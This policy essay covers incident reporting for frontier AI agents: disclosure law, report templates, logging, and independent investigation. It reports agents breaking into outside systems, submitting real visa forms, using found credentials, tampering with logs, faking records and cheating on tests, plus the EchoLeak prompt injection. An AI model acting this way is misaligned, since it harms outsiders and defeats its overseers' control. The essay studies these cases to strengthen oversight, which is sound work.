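Most arguments for secrecy concern which details to release and when, and do not justify hiding that an incident happened. Once the vulnerability is fixed, a public summary can cover which company's agent was involved, what it did and when, when the company found out, who was affected and what has changed, without revealing how the agent got in. OpenAI already publishes cases at roughly this level of detail, which suggests that a frontier developer can tolerate this much disclosure.

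The states will publish summaries, but with little detail. California's emergency office must produce an annual report of "anonymized and aggregated information" from 2027, and New York's office from 2028. Both reports must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's office may add anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, but California's report is only required to cover critical safety incidents that the emergency office has reviewed. The Hugging Face breach did not meet California's threshold, so it need not appear in that report, and readers could get the impression that there were few incidents in 2026.

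Aggregation works when there are many reports. Under NIS2, governments send the EU's cybersecurity agency anonymised figures every three months, drawn from thousands of companies. With only a handful of frontier developers, an anonymised account will be either too vague to learn from or so specific that everyone in the industry can identify the developer. A standard should therefore require each case to be published separately, with the developer named, within perhaps 30 days of the repair. A regulator could extend that period, but should state the reason and set an end date.

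NIS2 also has a useful precedent for urgent cases. If public awareness is needed to prevent or handle a significant incident, or disclosure is otherwise in the public interest, the authority can, after consulting the company, inform the public itself or require the company to do so. New York could move in this direction without a new law, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) says the state's office may consider further reporting or publication requirements by regulation, including for information after a critical safety incident.

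### Investors and materiality

Investors already receive some incident information, but only when it is material. According to the National Law Review, a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would think it important when deciding whether to invest. This test comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. For uncertain events, materiality under *Basic v. Levinson* depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude, so a small chance of an enormous loss can be material.

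In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose basing AI disclosure on this test. They want the SEC to issue guidance on which AI risks are material, add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K, require a section on AI governance and risk in companies' annual reports, and pursue companies that mislead investors about AI.

The brief's evidence of a gap is a collection of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing agreements and financial results. This shows that companies use the form to announce good news about AI, but not how many material incidents companies left out, because the data excludes undisclosed incidents. Lawsuits are more suggestive of a gap. American securities class actions over misleading statements about AI rose from 7 in 2023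 to 14 in 2024, with another 12 by the time the brief appeared in October 2025.

The proposal has advantages. The SEC already exists, courts have applied materiality for decades, and investors can sue a company that hides a material fact. Strauss and colleagues believe that the 2023 cybersecurity rule has made disclosures far more timely and comparable. But the National Law Review counted 41 companies that had used Form 8-K to disclose a new cybersecurity incident since April 2024, and only 15 of them used Item 1.05. The other 26 used Item 8.01, a general heading for other events that lets a company disclose early without conceding that the incident is material. Amended filings often didn't make clear when the company had learned the new facts.

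For frontier AI, the main obstacle has been that OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and private companies don't file 8-Ks. Companies once had to register with the SEC when they reached 500 shareholders of record. The 2012 JOBS Act raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited investors, and stopped counting employees paid in stock. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would reverse these changes. Anthropic's filing for a public offering in October 2026 may close the gap for that company, but only because it chose to go public.

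Materiality works much less well for a grave incident that costs the company little. In a hypothetical case, a listed developer has annual revenue of $60 billion and a market value of $800 billion. During an internal test, one of its agents breaks into a water company's control system. The agent could change how much chlorine goes into a city's drinking water, but it leaves after copying a file. The developer closes the gap and spends $3 million on the investigation. That is 0.005% of its revenue, an amount too small by itself to matter to any reasonable investor.

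Weighing probability against magnitude doesn't change much. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent would have altered the chlorine, and that the developer would then have faced $20 billion in claims. The expected loss is $20 million, or 0.0025% of the company's value, which is negligible to a shareholder. A public health official would regard a 1 in 1,000 chance of poisoning a city as an emergency, but most of the harm would fall on people other than shareholders, and the test counts that harm only as far as it affects the company.

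Investors may also care about indirect costs, such as lost customers, new regulation and lawsuits like the one California brought after the Hugging Face breach. For some incidents, these would be enough to meet the materiality test. But many of these costs arise only if the public finds out. A company that expects to keep an incident quiet can conclude that it will cost little, judge it immaterial and not disclose it.

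The examples of material AI incidents that Strauss and colleagues give also involve harm to the company or its customers: systematic model failures, major service outages, errors that require widespread remedies for customers, and loss of access to an essential outside model. The examples do not include an agent that breaks into a stranger's server without doing damage.

An AI-incident item on Form 8-K would still be worth having to protect shareholders. It would suit a listed bank whose lending model fails better than it would suit a frontier developer whose agent escapes its control. If it were the only rule, it could also cause harm, because a public filing four business days after a finding of materiality might come before the victim had repaired its system. The Attorney General can delay a filing only for substantial risks to national security or public safety. The developer's duty to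 warn the victim and the regulator should therefore depend on what its system did, regardless of the effect on the share price. If the incident is also material, the investor filing can follow, but it should omit how the system got in until the victim has fixed the vulnerability.

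## What an incident report should contain

A regulator who receives the short incident form that California and New York require might still not know which version of the model acted, what it could access, or whether the developer has fixed anything.

Several organisations have designed longer templates. The OECD published 29 criteria in 2025 as a global benchmark for incident reports. CSET followed its hybrid reporting proposal with a list of components for mandatory reports, and the European Commission has a template for serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. Sidhu and colleagues compared these three and then drafted their own.

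### The templates field by field

The table follows Sidhu and colleagues' comparison and CSET's summary of its own list.

| Field | OECD | CSET | European Commission | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Timeline | Timeline | Start, end and detection, without formal definitions | Start, end and detection, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
| System | Level of autonomy; whether several systems interacted | System cards, model cards and datasheets | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Model name, version, type and architecture |
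| Deployment setting | Context of use and usage rights | Context and circumstances | Less emphasis | Intended use, actual use, connected tools |
| Cause | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse, overreliance and human error | Detailed categories from the start | What went wrong and the likely cause; root cause in the final report | Checklist of suspected factors, plus a description |
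| Harm and severity | Type and severity | Type and severity, plus frequency, whether the harm can be repaired, and whether people could opt out | Type and severity | Type, numbers affected, economic damage |
| People affected | Many groups, including children, businesses and trade unions | Affected entities and individuals | Mainly users | Users and non-users, counted separately |

The templates differ partly because their designers wanted reports for different purposes. A regulator needs only a short form if it is deciding which cases to investigate. It needs every company to use the same categories in the same way if it wants to find patterns across companies, and far more technical detail if it wants to establish the cause from the report alone.

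The Commission's approach to reporting causes works best for incidents involving AI agents. A developer that has just found a strange entry in its logs rarely knows why the agent acted as it did, so most of its answers to a long checklist on the first day would be guesses.

The Commission's focus on users works poorly for agents, because the people they harm often have no connection to the developer. A form for agent incidents needs a separate entry for outsiders, like the one in Sidhu and colleagues' template. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template for general-purpose models includes serial numbers and firmware versions, but these would make more sense in its separate template for high-risk systems. A frontier developer should instead identify the exact version of the model and of its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools.

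Sidhu and colleagues' template has its own gaps, because they designed it for systems already in use. Its checklist of intended uses includes facial recognition, hiring and medical diagnosis, and its checklist of harms includes physical injury, discrimination and damage to reputation. An agent under test that broke into a stranger's server would come under "other" in the list of uses and quite possibly in the list of harms. The field for the system's autonomy and connected tools is optional but should be compulsory for agents.

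Dates need tighter definitions too. The Commission's "end date" could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues define it as the day the system returned to normal functioning. That definition works for an outage, but an agent that misbehaves during a test and then finishes the test has no such day. A report on an agent should give the dates of its first and last known acts in the incident, the detection, each notice to an affected party, and the fix.

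Sidhu and colleagues' comparison does not cover corrective steps. CSET's entry on whether harm can be repaired is about the damage, not what the developer changed. A standard should require the developer to list each corrective step with its date, the person responsible and the test that showed it worked. It should also separate containment, such as cutting an agent off from the internet, from correction, such as retraining the model to stop looking for ways around a blocked page.

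### First reports, final reports and uncertainty

Sidhu and colleagues would limit the first report to what the reporter can reasonably provide: which system was involved, how people were using it, the main types of harm, their approximate size, and suspected causes. A frontier developer can add the agent's task and permissions, since both should be in its records. The final report should add the full sequence of actions, the root cause, confirmed numbers of people affected, the cost, and the corrective steps. The regulator assigns the first report a number, and later reports have the same number so that readers can follow the case.

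Requiring reporters to mark answers as known, estimated or unknown is the best idea in the template. The label would be more useful with a range and a reason. Suppose an agent has copied files from a supplier's server. The developer's first report could give the number of files as "estimated, 200 to 900, from the volume of outbound traffic", and the number of people named in them as "unknown; the supplier is checking and expects an answer by 14 March". If the supplier later counts 412 files, the final report would list "known, 412" alongside the original estimate. A regulator could then see whether a company's early estimates are usually too low.

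Causes need a similar label. One taxonomy that Sidhu and colleagues describe marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", which lets a developer report a suspected cause without claiming it is confirmed.

A fourth label, "withheld", would cover facts that the company knows but has decided not to give. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a reasonable choice for a public document, and Anthropic was open about it. On a form without the label, the omission would look like ignorance or an oversight. Companies should rarely need the label in the confidential version for the regulator.

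### Severity

The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists the agent's uninstructed actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems as two factors that affect severity. A report should record them in separate fields, because an alarming action can have almost no effect.

The visa applications show why an incident report should cover conduct and result separately. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its October account, some of which involved government websites, had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House task force called the incidents Anthropic had disclosed "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic was rating the result, while the task force was describing the conduct, and anyone assigning a single severity score would have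 had to choose between the two.

A report should state the harm so far, the harm that could reasonably have followed, and which control failed. The potential harm is speculative, and a developer will be tempted to understate it. One way to limit this is to assume the agent took the same actions and change only what the developer did not control, such as what was stored on a server.

### What an agent incident adds

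Most of the fields so far would suit any AI system. Agents also use tools, follow long chains of steps and react to whatever they find along the way. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation that trace an accident back from an individual's mistake to an organisation's practices. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

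- System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include training data, feedback, learning methods, scaffolding and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task. The instructions may be vague, a tool may be unavailable or have more permissions than the task needs, or a web page may contain a prompt injection.
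- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did with its inputs. It can fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice badly.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. Their example is a coding agent adding payments to a website. It might overlook a payment route already in the code (observation) or fail to recognise that a subscription requires repeated billing (understanding). It might also build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists (decision) or leave out error handling (execution).

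A cognitive error is the most immediate cause of an incident, but system and contextual factors lead up to it, so one incident usually has causes in more than one group. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it was a system factor. Public information doesn't show which cognitive error Copilot made. It may have mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted user's request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first error would call for clearer separation between users' instructions and outside text, and the second for changes to the model's training. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't judge how well without the agent's logs and the record of what Microsoft changed.

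The framework helps more with organising an investigation than with completing it. Ezell and colleagues concede that the line between system and context can blur. A misspecified reward in training, for example, could go under either. Developers should be able to select more than one group in a report and cite the evidence for each.

### Activity logs and tool permissions

An activity log records everything that went into and came out of an agent. For the model, this includes prompts, web pages, reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem) and actions. Scaffolding, filters and any other models in the system need separate logs. If a filter blocked a request and the agent found another way to proceed, a log of the model alone might not show why the agent changed its approach.

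A report should quote a reasoning trace as evidence of what the agent wrote, but should not treat it as a reliable account of why the agent acted. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's trace showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite findings that traces do not always match the reasoning behind an action, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour.

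Ezell and colleagues propose that the report contain redacted extracts from the logs, the exact versions of the model and system, and a list of the agent's tools and what each one allowed it to do. The developer would keep the complete logs, the history of changes to the system, and the details of each tool use, and give them to investigators on request.

The tool records should also show how the agent got access. It may have needed no login, used the user's or the developer's credentials, created its own account, or used credentials it found. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly used credentials it had found online to reach Census Bureau data. Searching for passwords is a more worrying tendency than using one the developer provided, which may only mean that the agent has too many permissions.

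Developers can be wrong about permissions, too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A report that listed only the intended permissions would have omitted the most important one, internet access. Incident reports should therefore give both the permissions the developer meant to grant and what the agent could actually reach, with network records as evidence for the latter.

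### Attributing an action to an agent

A developer may run thousands of copies of the same model at once, so a report that names only the model does not identify which run to examine. One agent may also start others. According to the federal guidance, an agent system may contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them.

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and identifiers for the model or component. For agents that start other agents, each run could have its own number, and each sub-agent's number could point back to the agent that started it. The federal guidance advises developers to route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway. If the gateway attaches the run's number to every outgoing request, the developer can use the time and address of an entry in a victim's server log to trace it to one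 run, and then to the instruction that began that run.

This works only if the agents cannot tamper with the record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with parts of their own logs. Sidhu and colleagues want logs stored so that unauthorised changes can be detected and access is limited. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs. The gateway should therefore write the log to storage that no agent can reach.

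Tracing an incident to a run does not settle which agents were responsible. If one agent plans a break-in and a sub-agent carries it out, the log will show which of them sent the request, but the report should name both and describe their communication.

### How long to keep records

Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend similar practices, in which the developer sets a default storage period and extends it if an investigation needs more time.

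Thirty days would have been too short for the false police tip, and possibly for the Medicare breach. Anthropic took roughly four months to detect the visa application submitted in May. The clearest case is Anthropic's search for break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including sub-agents' logs, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

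All of those came from the company's own tests and internal use. The 30-day default for users' data need not apply there, so a longer retention period is easier to justify. A standard could require developers to keep the logs of any internal run with live internet access for at least a year, which would cover the January case with some months to spare. Storage costs money, but Anthropic evidently still had hundreds of millions of transcripts to search.

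Once a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, it should keep everything related to the incident until the regulator closes the case, including records of earlier runs of the same task and the system's change history. In November, NIST listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work, so official advice on the details may improve.

### Users' privacy

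Customers' sessions are harder to include because a log of what an agent did for someone also shows what that person asked for, and perhaps their emails, purchases or medical worries. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less personal data can leave too little detail to trace an incident, while keeping everything increases the risk of a leak. Replacing names with codes helps, but they cite research showing that attackers can still recover sensitive information from anonymized data.

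The conflict is smaller if developers keep separate records of the conversation and the agent's actions. The action record would contain the time, the run number, the tool, the destination and whether the request succeeded. A developer could keep it for a year and delete the conversation after 30 days unless something in the action record looked wrong. The action record can still reveal sensitive information, such as a visit to an abortion clinic's booking page, so the developer should encrypt the record and log each time someone opens it. Investigators should see only the runs connected to a numbered incident.

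Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. This is better than keeping everyone's logs for the same long period, and developers can tell users about the longer period when they grant the agent that permission.

Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want such an agreement, but it may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues propose strict eligibility rules for these agreements, mainly to reduce misuse. A standard could also require the customer to keep the action record, which would preserve the evidence without giving the developer a copy.

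### The visa applications as a worked example

The table shows a completed first report and final report for the 20 visa applications, as if Anthropic had filed the first on Thursday 8 October 2026, the day it contacted the State Department. Of the four kinds of behaviour in Anthropic's account, this case best fits "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The numbers come from a State Department official cited by Curi and colleagues, and the task description comes from Hoefer. "Not found" marks fields for which no public answer was found, though Anthropic could presumably fill in most of them.

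| Field | First report, 8 October 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Known: submitted 20 incomplete non-immigrant visa applications through the department's public web form | Full sequence of actions: not found |
| First and last act | Known to the month: one application in May, 19 in August | Exact times: not found |
| Detection | Estimated: late September | Exact day: not found. Method: an internal audit that began in July, according to Cross |
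| Notice to affected party | Known: 8 October | No change |
| Model and version | Known: an Anthropic model under test. Version: not found | Version: not found. Cross calls it "non-frontier" |
| Task | Known: fill in a practice copy of a government form | Exact instructions: not found |
| Tools and permissions | Known: it could reach the live internet | Whether the developer intended that, and what other tools it had: not found |
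| Runs and agents involved | Not found | Not found |
| Cause | Potential: the practice copy failed to load | Root cause: not found |
| Harm so far | Known: the department processed none of the applications, and nobody compromised its systems | Staff time and cost: not found |
| People affected | Known: the State Department. Whether the forms contained real people's details: not found | Not found |
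| Harm that could have followed | Not found | Not found |
| Containment | Known: Anthropic said the activity had stopped | Anthropic disabled live internet access for agents in internal testing, according to Cross |
| Correction of the model's behaviour | Not yet due | Not found |

A regulator could act on the first report, which is nearly complete, but the final report is mostly blank and lacks the answers that would help another developer.

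The number of runs is one of these. If a single run sent all 19 August applications, the agent may have kept retrying after each incomplete form, and a limit on repeated submissions might have stopped it. If 19 separate runs sent one each, the model repeatedly chose the live site on its own, so its training or the test needs to change. Either way, one report can provisionally cover the May and August incidents, assuming they had the same cause.

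The public accounts also differ on the cause. Hoefer writes that the practice form failed to load, while Cross writes that either it failed to load or the model closed it. Ezell and colleagues would call a form that does not load a contextual factor, and the agent's choice to look for the real form an error of decision. If the agent closed a working practice form, the context explains much less. The activity log would show which happened, and the instructions would show whether anyone had told the agent to stay on the practice site. If nobody had, vague instructions would be a contributing cause, but they would hardly excuse the agent's sending 20 visa applications to the government.

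### Categories, free text and the burden of reporting

Categories let regulators count incidents, but they hide differences between them. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A form could record both as collisions with the same type of injury and technical cause, even though they would need different fixes. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

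Free text can record unexpected details, but it is hard to compare across reports, and answers may be vague if the question is vague. Sidhu and colleagues partly address this by telling reporters what to cover. They ask for a plain description of what the system did, without explaining why, and a separate answer on suspected causes that considers the data, the model, the setting and the organisation.

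An incident report should probably use structured fields for facts that will still mean the same in ten years, such as dates, versions, permissions and numbers affected, and free text for what happened and why. The regulator's staff could add finer categories later and change them when the technology changes. Having the regulator classify incidents also keeps a company from choosing the mildest category for its own failure.

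Sidhu and colleagues' template has 17 compulsory fields, ranging from the reporter's details to the suspected causes, and one of them is filled in automatically. A frontier developer can manage that easily, and software could copy the times, versions and permissions from the logs. Root-cause analysis takes much more work, so a standard could require it only for harm events, acts that must always be reported, and near misses that the developer's own controls failed to stop.

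Outsiders need a much shorter form. In one study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A police officer who receives a strange tip, for example, can't supply a model version or a run number. The officer should only have to say what arrived, when, and how to get in touch. The regulator can ask developers to search their gateway logs for a match.

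## Investigation and correction after a report

An incident report helps prevent future incidents only if someone works out what went wrong and fixes it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve in time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, knew about the event, and an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send operators new instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open in a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

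AI reporting rules allow the same failure. NIST's presentation *Information sharing incident reporting and incident response frontier AI risks* lists, as a common pitfall, the assumption that reporting mandates can substitute for a response. In California and New York, a developer can stop after its first short report. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

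### From a report to a repair

Follow-up starts with triage, in which the recipient decides which reports to investigate.

Root-cause analysis then works back from the immediate cause to the conditions behind it. Several such conditions contributed to the Hugging Face breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of OpenAI's agents had received impossible test tasks, which drove them to look for ways to cheat. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. They also went ahead with the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. Fixing only the impossible tasks would have left OpenAI with a model willing to attack outsiders when it got stuck.

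A corrective plan should include a fix for each cause of the incident. Verification means that someone outside the team that made the fix checks whether it works.

The last stage is to share the lessons with anyone who may have the same weakness. This happened after the Hugging Face breach, although no law required it. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for break-ins by its own models. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced its first results and encouraged other labs to run similar reviews. But other companies could learn only what OpenAI chose to publish. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that industry executives wanted to know more about how the hack happened.

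### Three models of follow-up

| | National Transportation Safety Board | Nuclear power | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Subpoenas, access to sites and records, interviews | The NRC can inspect, fine and shut down a plant | Could only ask for cooperation |
| Independence | Senate-confirmed members with fixed terms; no regulatory role | NRC commissioners also have fixed terms, but may have to judge their own rules | Homeland Security chose and could dismiss the members; those with conflicts of interest stepped aside |
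| What the public sees | Preliminary and final reports, and most of the factual evidence | Event notices, plants' written reports and severity ratings, but not operators' reviews of each other | Final reports |
| Do recommendations bind? | No, but the Transportation Secretary must reply | The NRC's rules and orders do; operators' advice to each other does not | No |

The NTSB investigates accidents to find their probable cause, not to assign liability. Courts may not admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Because few outsiders know an aircraft as well as its maker does, the board lets the manufacturer and the airline contribute technical staff to the investigation. It excludes their lawyers and insurers, and its own staff write the analysis. The board members' independence is less secure than the formal rules suggest, since President Trump dismissed the vice chair in 2025.

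When the board makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt it and, if not, why. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted more than four in five of its recommendations. That rate is high for advice, probably in large part because the FAA can turn a recommendation into a rule that every airline must follow.

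Corrections can still miss the cause of an incident. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 as an accident that led to stricter rules. The FAA, on orders from Congress, raised the minimum experience for co-pilots to 1,500 flight hours. But both pilots of Flight 3407 already had more than that, and the NTSB had blamed the captain's wrong response to a stall warning. A corrective plan for AI should state which finding each step addresses, so that readers can spot such mismatches.

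### How nuclear power follows up

Nuclear plants must notify the NRC of an event within one to 24 hours, depending on its severity. A fuller written report, generally due within 60 days, covers the cause, the corrective steps and any similar past events. The duty applies well before anyone is in danger. Ortega gives the example of a utility that notified the NRC in 2024, when nothing suggested an impending meltdown, because a secondary containment system that would limit the release of radiation in a meltdown had not worked for eight hours.

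The NRC's quality rules also require a plant to find the cause of any significant fault and act to stop it from recurring. At least two NRC inspectors work at each plant and can check that it has done so. This is the clearest precedent for requiring AI developers to correct what they report. But an agency that both regulates and investigates may have to investigate its own failures. President Carter appointed a separate commission to examine Three Mile Island, and it was highly critical of the NRC.

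Countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event was. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. An event that harmed nobody can still reach level 3 if it left too few working safeguards. The scale would be a useful model for AI near misses, but countries rate their own events, and early ratings can be far too low. Japan rated the Fukushima disaster at level 4 on 12 March 2011 and at level 7 a month later. An AI scale would need to mark early ratings as provisional, and someone other than the developer should confirm them.

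Nuclear operators also share lessons among themselves. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide founded a similar association after Chernobyl. Teams from other plants visit a plant, review how it runs and report confidentially. In the United States, a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is the nearest equivalent in AI, but it is much weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as narrowly limited to risks to national security and public safety.

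### The rise and end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year with members from government and industry. It completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. In its Microsoft report, the board called the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The board could not issue subpoenas, but its Microsoft review suggests that such a board can produce a tough report when a company cooperates.

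Biden's order told the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies breached several federal agencies, but the board never published a review of it. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A statute would not fully protect an AI investigator, but it would prevent a department from shutting the investigator down on its own authority.

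### Proposals for AI

In March 2024, before the breaches of 2026, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposed an independent body to investigate AI incidents. GovAI now recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix the failures, checking that they make the fixes, and sharing the lessons with the rest of the industry.

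Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. It could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, investigations would begin only when clear triggers were met and would be limited to the incident, and one agency would take priority so that several didn't investigate the same event. Arnold and Llerena write that no current agency has both the mandate and the expertise.

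Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a system closer to the NRC's, limited to threats to national security. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk of events such as a major cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would coordinate any emergency response. It could then investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model and some access to its internal workings, and order changes.

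Ortega illustrates this with an invented case in which someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer reports the incident six hours after discovering it. About three weeks later, the agency begins to analyse the cause and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past a safety filter. It collects more inputs that would have got past the filter and makes all the relevant developers test their systems against them. This is the best feature of the proposal, because a fix at one company would become a requirement for every company with the same weakness.

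Ortega acknowledges that if incidents are defined by the developer's own claims, a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release to check that it contains the essential claims. More seriously, the proposal covers only models that the public can use. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, so the proposal would not have covered the incident unless lawmakers had extended it to internal use.

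The choice between the two models depends partly on candour. Engineers will probably speak more freely to an investigator who can't order their employer to stop a project. But the NTSB can work without that power because the FAA has it. The United States has no equivalent of the FAA for frontier AI, so an AI version of the NTSB would send its recommendations mainly to the companies, much as the Cyber Safety Review Board did. GovAI's proposal needs both an investigator and a regulator that can enforce the repair plan.

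### What the voluntary investigations of 2026 found

Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. Early descriptions of the breach had blamed a single overzealous agent, according to the Chartered Governance Institute's *New report on AI hack raise serious governance questions*. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to do so more to learn how the test's scoring software worked than to steal the answers. Agents had faked records in at least 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes the investigators found were small trials.

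The investigators expanded and revised their report after OpenAI gave them more access. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 that covered most of the agents involved.

They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and whether they concealed it. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period covered, which ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

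OpenAI examined some of this itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company published a 37-page post-mortem on the same day as the outside team's 91-page report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* seeks to explain why the company's safeguards failed, and OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore has only the accounts of OpenAI and the advisers it engaged on the questions that matter most for preventing another breach.

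An invited investigator also has to consider whether they will be invited back. Wijk and colleagues wrote that a harsh report might discourage developers from giving outsiders access, and that this concern had affected their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not face that pressure.

A company may make repairs before an independent review has reached its findings, as Anthropic did. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed its incidents to poor operational security and two flaws in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It described changes the company had already made, while METR's independent review was still only planned. Anthropic was right to make repairs without waiting for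 the review. But a company that has announced its diagnosis may be reluctant to accept a different one, so the first repairs should count as provisional until the review is finished.

### Behaviour that nobody can reproduce exactly

A model given the same instructions twice may act differently, and with 1,200 agents reacting to each other's messages, an exact rerun is impossible. Air crash investigators don't repeat the crash either. They rely on recorders, wreckage and tests of individual parts. AI investigators can use logs in the same way and rerun the model many times to see how often it misbehaves.

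Measuring a rate also lets developers test a fix, if they do enough runs. Suppose a model tried to break into outside systems in 1 of every 200 test runs before a fix. If the developer then does 200 runs without a break-in attempt, that is weak evidence that the fix worked, because even if it did nothing, the chance of 200 clean runs would be 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%. For 600 clean runs, it would be about 5%. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and the Hugging Face agents were not, so investigators would also have to test groups of agents, which costs much more.

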